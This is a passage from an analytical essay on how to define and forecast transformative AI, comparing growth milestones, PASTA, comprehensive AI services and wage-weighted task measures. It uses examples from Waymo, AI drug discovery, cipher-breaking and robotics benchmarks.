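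Other forecasters have chosen a much lower threshold. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives two forecasts of when economic growth will exceed 5%. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, expected this between 2035 and 2040, and a more cautious speaker expected it between 2055 and 2060. Both were forecasting the same event, so the 20-year gap reflects a real disagreement about AI progress. Neither forecast can be compared with Cotra's 2050, because an economy growing at 5% takes 14 years to double.

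The milestone is also ambiguous about adoption. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she likewise spoke of one or more systems "capable of" causing a tenfold acceleration. Davidson's summary omits this condition and refers to AI that drives growth to 20–30%. Suppose that in 2035 AI could produce 25% growth if everyone adopted it, but regulation and slow-moving firms hold growth to 4%. Cotra's milestone would have passed, but Davidson's would not. Nobody could confirm from the statistics that Cotra's had passed, because the 25% would be an estimate of growth under full adoption.

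### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a narrower kind of transformative AI that he called PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up progress in science and technology. He wanted to avoid the baggage of the debate about AGI, and he thought AGI wasn't necessary for this century to be the most important in history.

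PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky imagined companies training some AIs to write papers and others to design manufacturing processes or check for errors, with "manager" AIs dividing up the work. At some point, a set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person. (Whether such collections could change the world before a general system exists is a question in its own right.)

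Karnofsky focused on science because he thought the number of human minds limits how quickly new ideas appear. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do part of it, and the population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which is Davidson's loop with AI in place of people. The milestone is therefore a cause that he expects to have large effects. An observer could in principle recognise it before growth statistics changed, but only by accepting his account of its effects.

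### Why a capable system may change little at first

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against forecasting when a kind of machine will arrive. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war almost immediately. They argue that AGI would have neither property.

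Once a capable system exists, companies still have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work, and legislators have to decide what they will allow. These steps took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI, so they think no level of capability brings an immediate economic impact. If they are right, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on when a company announces that it has reached AGI.

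Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also a problem for definitions based on effects. They consider OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work potentially very useful, but they point out that it describes the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not and will not do, and no laboratory can test a model for that. They conclude that such definitions have little practical use because they don't help anyone anticipate how adoption will go.

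This is a serious problem for a company that wants to announce AGI on the day it releases a model. It is less serious for a forecaster. A weather forecast also describes the state of the world, and nobody expects to settle it by inspecting the clouds the day before. (Whether the answer comes early enough to serve as a warning is another matter.)

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they underestimate what AGI would be like. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says AGI will be able to do whatever lets skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Patel thinks AGI would have an even easier time, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who was happy with one copy could start another without the usual risk of a bad hire.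 Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. In late 2025, AI companies were earning only a tiny fraction of that, which Patel took as evidence that the models were not good enough.

Immigrants are a less encouraging example than Byrnes suggests. A foreign doctor may wait years for a licence, and no country has a procedure for licensing an AI as a doctor. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* also asks what Patel would expect if AI companies stopped making new models today. It seems very likely that people would go on finding new uses for the existing ones, and if so, slow adoption explains at least part of the shortfall in revenue.

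Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind a system like OpenAI's 2025 model o3, but far better engineered and still unable to learn new skills from experience. They think such a system could meet some definitions of AGI. Patel reserves the term for AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which in his view requires learning on the job. Firms would surely adopt the second system faster than the first. So Patel could be right about AGI as he defines it, while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the systems that companies are likely to announce.

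AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to a paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers a different reply that doesn't depend on how most firms behave. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. AI companies come first, since they face little regulation and already use their own latest models, followed by governments and armed forces. Even in cautious professions, individuals may not wait for their institutions. The response cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, at a time when hospitals had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

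Narayanan and Kapoor's longer paper had already questioned such figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both numbers are old, but they show that a milestone defined by adoption must specify what to count, since AI had spread remarkably fast among people but was still used for very little work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in their later newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the core of their view is a causal account of how AI affects society, which does not depend on any specific impact. They call this a very weak claim, and it doesn't establish that adoption will take decades. Slow adoption also doesn't mean that the eventual change will be small. The agricultural revolution, one of Karnofsky's two standards for a transformative change, was very gradual. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticises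 Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies.

A date for AGI alone leaves out the delay between having a capable system and seeing its effects. That delay could be months if Patel is right, or decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are.

### Are these definitions any less vague?

Critics of the term "transformative AI" say it is no clearer than "advanced AI", and they have a good argument against the rough definition, which compares AI's effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of that revolution, but it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, with help from computers. Someone could therefore reasonably claim that ordinary software has already been as transformative as the steam engine.

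Cotra's version avoids this problem because it requires growth to speed up. Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, so computers do not appear to have accelerated it. Critics also ask how anyone would know that AI had caused faster growth. This would be hard to establish if growth were 5%, because a recovery from a recession or a boom in poorer countries might explain the rise. Growth of 25% would be unprecedented, so few people would doubt that something new had caused it, and AI would be the obvious candidate.

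A more damaging objection is that many people fear something other than fast growth. A government could use AI to monitor everyone and make itself impossible to remove while the economy grew by 1% a year, reaching about four and a half times its original size after 150 years. A war fought with AI weapons would reduce output. Karnofsky's 2016 definition covers both cases because it includes surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the growth definition leaves them out. It would also miss a collapse in wages during ordinary growth, which is what the student is worried about. So growth can serve as one milestone among several but not as a general definition of transformative AI.

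PASTA is somewhat less vague than AGI. It covers only research and development, and it avoids arguments about what counts as a single system. It also doesn't require anyone to choose between a typical scientist and the best one as the standard, as long as the research gets done. But it still requires AI to automate all the necessary activities, and someone has to decide which ones those are. Drug development, for example, requires people to volunteer for trials and regulators to approve the results. If those activities count, AI cannot automate them all, however good it is at science. If they don't, PASTA could exist while new medicines arrive hardly any faster.

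Karnofsky also doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. Computers already do most of scientists' calculations, and a scientist from 1900 might think that machines had taken over most of the work. The remaining human share could shrink gradually over many years, with growth no faster than today's. Karnofsky expects the feedback loop to cause an explosion, but that is a prediction about PASTA's effects, and the definition would be clearer without it. A forecaster could ask separately when AI will be able to do the research and how much faster science will then advance.

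Of all these proposals, Karnofsky's jobs criterion comes closest to being checkable. It sets a limit on cost, rules out human help and fixes the list of tasks at 2016. The fixed list addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people move to new tasks as machines take over the old ones, so that "most valuable work" keeps changing. Someone would still have to draw up the list and find out which tasks AI can do.

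## Could specialised systems change the world before a general one?

Many specialised systems could together reach a milestone defined by its effects before anyone builds a general one. Drexler (2019) makes the most detailed argument that AI would develop this way in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task for a client, and thought the collection could become as capable as any AGI. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

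LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Translating well may require a lot of knowledge about chemistry or history, but the system uses that knowledge only to translate. Drexler contrasts such systems with an AGI agent, which pursues open-ended goals and, in the version he criticises, keeps rewriting itself to become more capable.

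### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler assumes, as most AGI forecasters do, that advances in AI will gradually make it possible to automate every human task. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI can gradually automate that too.

Developing a new AI system then becomes a service like any other. A client describes a need, and different systems interpret it, propose a design, build the new system, test it and monitor it in use. If these systems can produce a service for any new task, the collection can eventually do whatever a general agent could. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the collection would have that ability even if none of its members did.

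Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles, with larger tiles for broader services. When a request falls into a gap, a development service makes a new tile, which costs more and takes longer the first time. With such a system, he sees little reason to build an AGI agent, and he expected high-level services to come first.

One general model could also do all the tasks in AI research, so the argument about automating research doesn't by itself favour specialised systems. Drexler prefers them because research divides into loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips and writing benchmarks, and no single job requires every skill. A system optimised for one job also wastes no computing power on the others. When he was writing, different networks were used to recognise faces, play Go and translate French, and he thought it would be surprising if one design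 turned out to be best for all three.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was sceptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In a forum version, *Comments on CAIS*, he summed up his objection as a dilemma. It is harder to make sure that more powerful services are safe, but harder to combine less powerful ones "in a way that's competitive with unified agents".

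Combining services takes work because someone has to decide what each one passes to the others. Suppose a firm uses separate programs for invoices, email and payments. A supplier emails new bank details, but the payments program never receives them, so the money goes to the old account. The firm can fix this by connecting the email and payments programs. But ten programs have 45 possible pairwise connections and a hundred have 4,950, and someone has to work out which of these are useful, though most aren't. Drexler replies that a general agent must also integrate its skills somehow, and that hiding the integration inside one opaque system doesn't make it simpler. That is true of the finished system, but its developers may have less to design if training integrates the skills.

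A single agent might also learn more from its work, because it can apply what one task teaches it to the next. Drexler points out that services can learn from far more experience than any individual has. For instance, a company can pool data from all its self-driving cars and send every car the improved software. But pooling adds experience of the same task, so it doesn't help a driving system learn to process invoices.

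The dispute therefore depends largely on transfer, or how much learning one skill helps with another. Training one model on everything could produce better results than training a hundred models separately if transfer is strong, but if it is weak, a general model is little more than a bundle of specialists that is expensive to run. Drexler expected skills to spread mainly through reuse, with many larger systems calling on the same service, though nobody could have settled in 2019 how far transfer would go. He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought that someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it.

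People who cite specialised systems as a reason to focus less on AGI may mean that such systems are enough to cause large changes, that they will arrive before general ones, or that they will stay competitive after general ones exist. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a specialised system could transform an industry and be replaced by a general model five years later.

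### Are specialised systems enough for large change?

Specialised machines with hardly any intelligence have already changed the whole manufacturing sector. According to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, the robots that automated most of manufacturing are usually fixed in place and repeat the same task forever. Epoch AI leaves most industrial robots out of its assessment of autonomous robots because they follow a script or a person controls them remotely. AI researchers have also tended to overestimate how much generality a task needs. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo gives chess as one of several "grand challenges" that were solved by systems far less general than people had expected.

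Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a good test of how far a purpose-built system can go in a less controlled setting. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports that the company operates in 15 metropolitan areas and, by its own figures, has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the company as saying it provides over half a million trips a week.

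Progress on freeways has been much slower. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 with freeways already in mind, but Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled its entire fleet of 3,871 cars for a software update and resumed the rides in July.

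On November 5, three cars entered another construction closure, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, while city rides continued. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers but said that an automated vehicle often "can't understand context".

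So a specialised system can be safer than people on average and still fail in situations that call for a different kind of understanding. A human driver who has never seen a police car weave across the lanes will probably work out what the officer wants. Waymo can train its cars for such cases, but it has to find them first. The ban also matters commercially because it slows airport trips. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told The New York Times that these trips account for a huge fraction of the value Waymo could create.

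In 2019, Ngo wrote that if most professions followed the pattern of self-driving cars, there might be massive social change well before AI became dangerous in the way that safety researchers usually discuss. Waymo shows that this pattern is possible but could be slow. If every occupation needed its own company and sixteen years of engineering, specialised systems would take many decades to automate most work. Drexler answered that AI would take over the engineering, so the speed of his scenario depends on automating AI research.

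Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is closer to Drexler's picture of many services working together. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI tools chose the protein to target, a second generated and refined the molecule, and a third helped predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

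These results are promising but come from a small, short trial. The Phase 3 trial gave its first patient a dose on September 9, 2026, and is meant to enrol 320 people and treat them for a year. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Specialised AI may have found a useful drug, but it hasn't yet changed how doctors treat the disease. The same molecule would need the same trial if a general model had proposed it.

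### Do they arrive first?

Specialised systems changed chess, protein structure prediction and driving before general ones did. Historical ciphers are a counterexample, because general models overtook the specialised AI that researchers were already building to break them. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

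One of these was a letter from 1809 to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer with no experience of historical codebreaking, gave GPT-6 Astra a prompt and a poor scan of the letter, which contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* (2026) reports that the model transcribed the signs, then searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had published without linking it to this letter. The key gave the meanings of 33 signs, which covered about a third of the text. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) reports that Astra then helped write a program to work out the rest. The model ran for about six hours, though Church's part took a few evenings.

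A set of specialised services could have done this, with one to read old handwriting, one to search archives and one to solve codes. But someone would have had to build and connect them, and few people would have paid for that. Church said historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important problems to solve. A general model has a large advantage on the many tasks that are rare, small or unprofitable, because nobody has to pay to develop a separate system for each one.

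Theoretical physics has many tasks of this kind. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. An expert in the right field could do a typical one in about a day, but the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Each problem had an answer that a computer could check and that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 without web access. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

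This goes against Drexler's expectation that diverse services would require diverse systems. Still, the model that solved these problems takes a problem, returns an answer and stops, and a separate process developed it, so it isn't the self-rewriting agent he argued against. In his terms it is a service, but one that covers an enormous range of tasks. It can also create narrower services on demand, as it did when it helped write a program for one cipher. Drexler seems to have been right that useful general capability needn't come from an agent with its own open-ended goals, but to have underestimated how much a single system would cover.

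### Do they stay competitive?

Robotics offers the best evidence on this question, because developers have built both specialised and general systems and tested them on the same tasks. The specialised systems are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The comparisons below come from Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

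| | General model | Specialised robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on LIBERO, a test of robot-arm tasks, July 2026 | 5.5% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 86% (MolmoAct) |
| Time to put a block in a paper-covered bowl | 7 minutes (Opus 5) | 7 seconds |
| Number of parameters, the values a model learns in training | Trillions, by estimate (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.3 billion (π0) |

GPT-6 Astra quickly narrowed the gap in success rates. On another task, putting a block in a bowl, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's earlier Fable 5. It briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of the specialised models, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that this lead depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well when the robot needed some knowledge, for example to arrange number tiles into the largest possible number. It struggled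 with precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, where the best specialised models did better.

Specialised models also remain much faster and cheaper than general ones. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which would be too slow for a car or most robots. When the testing company Robocurve had it stand three bottles upright with robotic arms, the average attempt cost $164.34 in AI processing. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that new control software cut that to $12.72 and the typical time to four minutes, with no change to the model. That is still roughly $190 an hour for a job that a person could do in seconds. But since the cost fell thirteenfold without a better model, today's gap is weak evidence of how long the specialised models' advantage will last.

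Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts slowly and is too large to run on board a robot. Developers may be able to combine general and specialised models. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. A general model could also produce simulations and training data for a small, fast specialised model.

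Specialised and general systems are also becoming harder to separate. Vision-language-action models are built on small language models, and some companies are training robot models to learn a new task from one demonstration. "Specialised" increasingly describes how a model is trained and used rather than a separate technology.

So specialised systems look uncompetitive for work like the physics calculations, which a general model can do in minutes or hours for a few dollars. They remain competitive where a system must act within a fraction of a second, run on small hardware or make precise movements. Driving requires quick reactions and very high reliability, which probably keeps Waymo's approach competitive for now.

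### General but uneven

Neither side of the 2019 debate quite described the leading AI models of late 2026. These models are general in that one model can attempt physics, codebreaking and robot control, but their abilities are far more uneven than a person's. The Economist contrasts AI's contribution to proving the Riemann hypothesis with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

A test released by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on November 25 shows how sharply a single robot's performance can vary between tasks. Nine language models each wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano. None got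 any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

AI's abilities are uneven within intellectual work too. Chandra and colleagues say their problems require known techniques to extend an existing result. In their experience, AI agents are poor at judging which questions are interesting and at switching to a related problem when the original one proves too hard. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. If they are right, an AI system can outperform a professor at calculations but still be worse at choosing which ones to do.

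People's abilities are uneven too, but in more predictable ways. An employer can safely assume that someone who can do research-level physics could load a washing machine or learn to. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) stresses that human workers do many different tasks and learn more on the job. An AI system's success at a hard task is poor evidence that it can do one that people find easy.

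This makes AGI a worse milestone for anyone interested in work. If a system must match people at everything, the date depends on its weakest ability. GPT-6.2 Astra would fail such a test because it can't do laundry, even if many physicists were using it. AI can affect the economy before it passes, and the more uneven its abilities are, the longer that gap could be. Under a milestone based on a share of tasks, physics counts when AI can do it, even if laundry comes later.

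The fastest recent gains in AI came from general models. This weakens a common argument for economic milestones, that forecasters can ignore general AI because narrow tools will automate the economy one occupation at a time. Waymo shows that narrow tools can automate work this way, but general models can improve in many fields at once, so the share of tasks that AI can do may jump when a company releases a new one. A forecaster who extrapolated from the slow spread of driverless taxis would miss such a jump. The better reason to leave generality out of the milestone is that it is a poor guide to which tasks a system can do.

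Unevenness is a problem for economic milestones too, because AI's share of human work means little until someone has fixed the list of tasks and decided how much each one counts. Understanding Robots notes that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra found hard might have put a different model at the top of RoboDojo's list of 42. Similarly, a forecaster could make AI's share look large by listing many kinds of calculation, or small by listing many kinds of housework.

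## How can "most economically valuable work" be turned into a test?

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easier to satisfy than "everything a human can do". "Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised programs could qualify, and "most" allows them to fail at some tasks, such as laundry. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure work or which year's economy to use.

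OpenAI attached a promise to this definition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether OpenAI must help a rival therefore depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which depends partly on how the forecaster measures economically valuable work.

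Other versions of the definition set different requirements. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". A program that translates any text it receives is automated but hardly autonomous. The version in Fortune (2025) covers only cognitive tasks and lets AI qualify by matching humans at them.

### Tasks, jobs or wages

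An invented economy of 100 workers shows how much depends on what one counts.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 24.5% |
| Clerks | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 24.5% |
| Drivers | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | 20.4% |
| Engineers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | 30.6% |

Suppose AI can do all the work of the clerks and engineers and none of the work of the carers and drivers. It can then do only 40 of the 100 jobs, but those jobs pay $2.7 million of the $4.9 million in total wages, or 55%. If "most" means more than half, this AI meets the charter's definition if we count wages but not if we count jobs.

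An AI that could do the work of the clerks and carers would instead cover 70% of jobs but only 49% of wages. A government preparing for unemployment should worry more about this second AI, since it threatens the jobs of 70 people rather than 40. An investor estimating how much firms might pay for AI would be more interested in the first.

Counting tasks gives another answer, which depends on how the list divides the work. Suppose an official handbook divides the engineers' work into 45 tasks, the clerks' into 25, the carers' into 20 and the drivers' into 10. The AI that can replace clerks and engineers can do 70% of these tasks. If the next edition splits the drivers' 10 tasks into 60 by listing every driving manoeuvre separately, the AI's share drops to 47%, though its abilities haven't changed.

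Weighting each task by pay solves this problem, because employers spend the same amount on driving however finely the handbook divides it. The result is the wage-weighted task share, the fraction of all wages that employers pay for tasks AI can do:

share = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the total that employers paid for task *i* in a chosen year, and *aᵢ* is 1 if AI can do the task at the required quality and cost, and 0 if it can't.

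Employers pay for whole jobs, so someone has to divide each salary among the worker's tasks. The obvious way is by time. If an engineer earning $150,000 spends a tenth of the year on paperwork, this method assigns $15,000 of her pay to paperwork. A clerk would have worked the same hours for $4,000. The higher figure makes sense if the engineer would use the freed time for more engineering, and the lower one if she wouldn't. Most well-paid people do some routine work, so the choice between these figures could move the total by several percentage points.

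Wages also measure value imperfectly. Parents aren't paid for looking after their own children, so an AI that could do it would get credit only for the childcare that families now pay others to do. Pay is also much higher in rich countries, so in a worldwide count one New York lawyer could weigh as much as dozens of farm labourers in poor countries. AI might be able to do the work that earns half of all wages while most of the world's workers still did jobs it could not do. Counting workers instead of wages avoids this problem but gives an hour of surgery the same weight as an hour of filing. I don't expect one measure to suit everyone, but a forecaster has to choose one before giving a date.

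### Before or after prices fall

In 1800, most people in the world worked in farming. In rich countries, machines now do most of what those people did by hand, so by the standards of 1800 they have long outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. But tractors and harvesters don't do most of the valuable work today, because food became much cheaper relative to wages and people moved into jobs that had hardly existed before. Tom Davidson, who studied explosive growth, has suggested that people may have automated more than 80% of even the cognitive tasks of 1700, using methods that fall far short of automating all of them.

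AI could create the same puzzle. Suppose the price of clerks' and engineers' work falls by 90% once AI does it, and customers buy the same amount as before. Spending on that work falls from $2.7 million to $270,000. Customers still spend $2.2 million on care and driving, so AI's share of spending is $270,000 ÷ $2,470,000, or 11%. If customers bought ten times as much of the cheaper work, they would still spend $2.7 million on it, and AI's share would stay at 55%.

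The 11% is a misleading measure of how much has changed, since 40 of the 100 workers have been competing with a machine whose work sells for a tenth of their old price. Someone in 1800 who was told that mechanised farming would one day make up only a few per cent of a rich country's economy might have concluded that farm machinery would matter little. This is a strong reason to value work at the prices of a fixed year before the change.

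There is a reasonable case for the other method. Over the next fifty years, software might gradually take over half of the tasks of 2025 while people move into new ones. If growth stayed ordinary, few people would say AGI had arrived. A stricter test would require AI to do more than half of the valuable work even after prices and jobs had adjusted, so that workers earned well under half of all income. But that test could miss a huge change, such as AI doing all office work for almost nothing while only manual work still paid well. AI's share of income would then be small, even though a student who had trained as an accountant would have no career.

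A fixed year works better for a forecast because both sides can inspect the jobs and wages in advance. It also keeps later wage changes from reversing the result. If competition from AI pushed the engineers' pay down to $90,000, the work that AI could do would fall from 55% to 49% of current wages, and a milestone already reached would appear unmet.

A fixed list of tasks goes out of date. One from 2018, the year of OpenAI's charter, would not include checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes. The longer a forecast runs, the more new work its list leaves out, so AI could cover most of the list but a much smaller share of the work people do by then. Forecasters could also report the share of the current year's work that AI covers, but they should use the original list to settle the forecast.

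### Physical work

If physical work doesn't count, and the carers and drivers do nothing else, the AI in the example can do 100% of the remaining work. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but METR's briefing does. It defines AGI as AI that can do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert could, including difficult projects lasting months.

Leaving out physical work makes sense if the question is when AI could run a software company or design a drug. It makes less sense if the question is when most people could lose their jobs, since 60 of the 100 workers in the example would not be counted. The boundary is also hard to draw, because carers keep records and engineers visit building sites. Sorting by occupation puts a carer's record-keeping under physical work, while sorting by task puts it under office work.

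### Four proposed measures

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. His test measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He hoped researchers would build general systems that could learn any job, but building a separate program for each job would produce the same score.

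This gives a score that can rise over the years, which is more informative than a single threshold. But "fraction of jobs" could mean the fraction of occupations or of positions. The AI that can replace clerks and engineers covers two of the four occupations, or 50%, but only 40 of the 100 positions. If each occupation counts equally, a developer could raise the score by automating many small ones, such as collecting tolls or reading meters, without automating nursing or teaching. Someone who doesn't work for the developer also needs to judge whether the AI does a job "acceptably".

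Fletcher and Vu Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer ends up hiring it. Mann would consider AI transformative once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This threshold is close to Karnofsky's jobs criterion, but Mann adds a procedure for checking it.

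An employer is a good judge in some ways, because she has her own money at stake and sees the whole job, including the parts that benchmarks leave out. But she may decide after a few weeks, before she discovers that 3% of the invoices went to the wrong supplier. She also doesn't learn what the agent costs to run, so a developer could spend more on computing than the job pays. A developer can also make a weak agent look good by reporting only successes. If each employer has a 5% chance of hiring the agent, a developer who applies to 100 employers has a 99.4% chance of at least one job offer (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The test therefore needs a fixed number of applications, a long trial and a limit on running costs.

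Some forecasters ask instead when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. A remote worker receives and returns all her work through a computer, so an AI could in principle take over without a body, and nobody has to decide which tasks are physical. But employers decide which jobs are remote, so the percentage could rise without any improvement in AI. Suppose AI can do 950 of 1,000 remote jobs, or 95%. If employers call 45 of the other 50 workers back to the office, AI can do 950 of the remaining 955, or about 99.5%. Forecasters can prevent this by fixing the list of jobs in advance. The high threshold is a harder problem, because the date will depend on the last few jobs needed to reach 99%, much as the date of AGI depends on a system's weakest ability.

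Davidson's scale runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could automate 100% of them, whether with one system or many. Assuming AI reaches 100% by 2100, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten.

These figures are about feasibility. Davidson expected adoption to be slower, with firms taking about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided that the AI does what people intend. His scale usefully separates feasibility from adoption, but this makes it hard to check, since nobody can observe what AI could automate if firms tried. When Davidson was writing, AI's economic impact was under $100 billion a year, and he inferred that it probably couldn't readily automate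 even 1% of tasks, but slow adoption could also explain the low figure. A company could instead overestimate what AI can automate by demonstrating tasks one at a time and adding up their value, because, as Davidson points out, the tasks within a job are connected in messy ways that make it hard to automate only some of them.

The measures can also rank the same AI systems differently. The table below assumes that the clerks and engineers in the example work remotely and are the only workers who do cognitive work.

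| Measure | AI that can replace clerks and engineers | AI that can replace clerks and carers |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's test, counting positions | 40% | 70% |
| Mann's test (50% needed) | 55%, passes | 49%, fails |
| Fully remote jobs (99% needed) | 100%, passes | 75%, fails |
| Davidson's scale | 100% | 44% |

The second AI is far ahead by Nilsson's measure but behind by the other three. A forecaster who switched measures could change their predicted date by many years without learning anything new about AI.

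### Sampling the wage bill

Auditors have a method that would make a wage-weighted test practical. They can't check every invoice in a large company, so they sometimes pick individual dollars at random from the accounts and examine the invoice each belongs to. Larger invoices contain more dollars, so they are more likely to be picked. Evaluators could likewise pick random dollars from the wages employers paid in 2025, find the task each dollar paid for, and have AI attempt that task in an ordinary workplace. The share of sampled tasks it completes is an estimate of the wage-weighted task share.

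They would need to announce the limits on cost, errors and human help in advance, and keep the tasks secret until developers had submitted their systems. A developer could then improve its score only by building AI that can do more of the work people are paid for. (An independent group would have to divide the salaries among tasks, for the reasons above.)

The test needs a fairly large sample of tasks. If AI can do a share *p* of the work and the test samples *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If the true share is 55%, a sample of 100 tasks gives a margin of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the share is above half. A sample of 1,000 tasks gives a margin of about 3 points, which is narrow enough.

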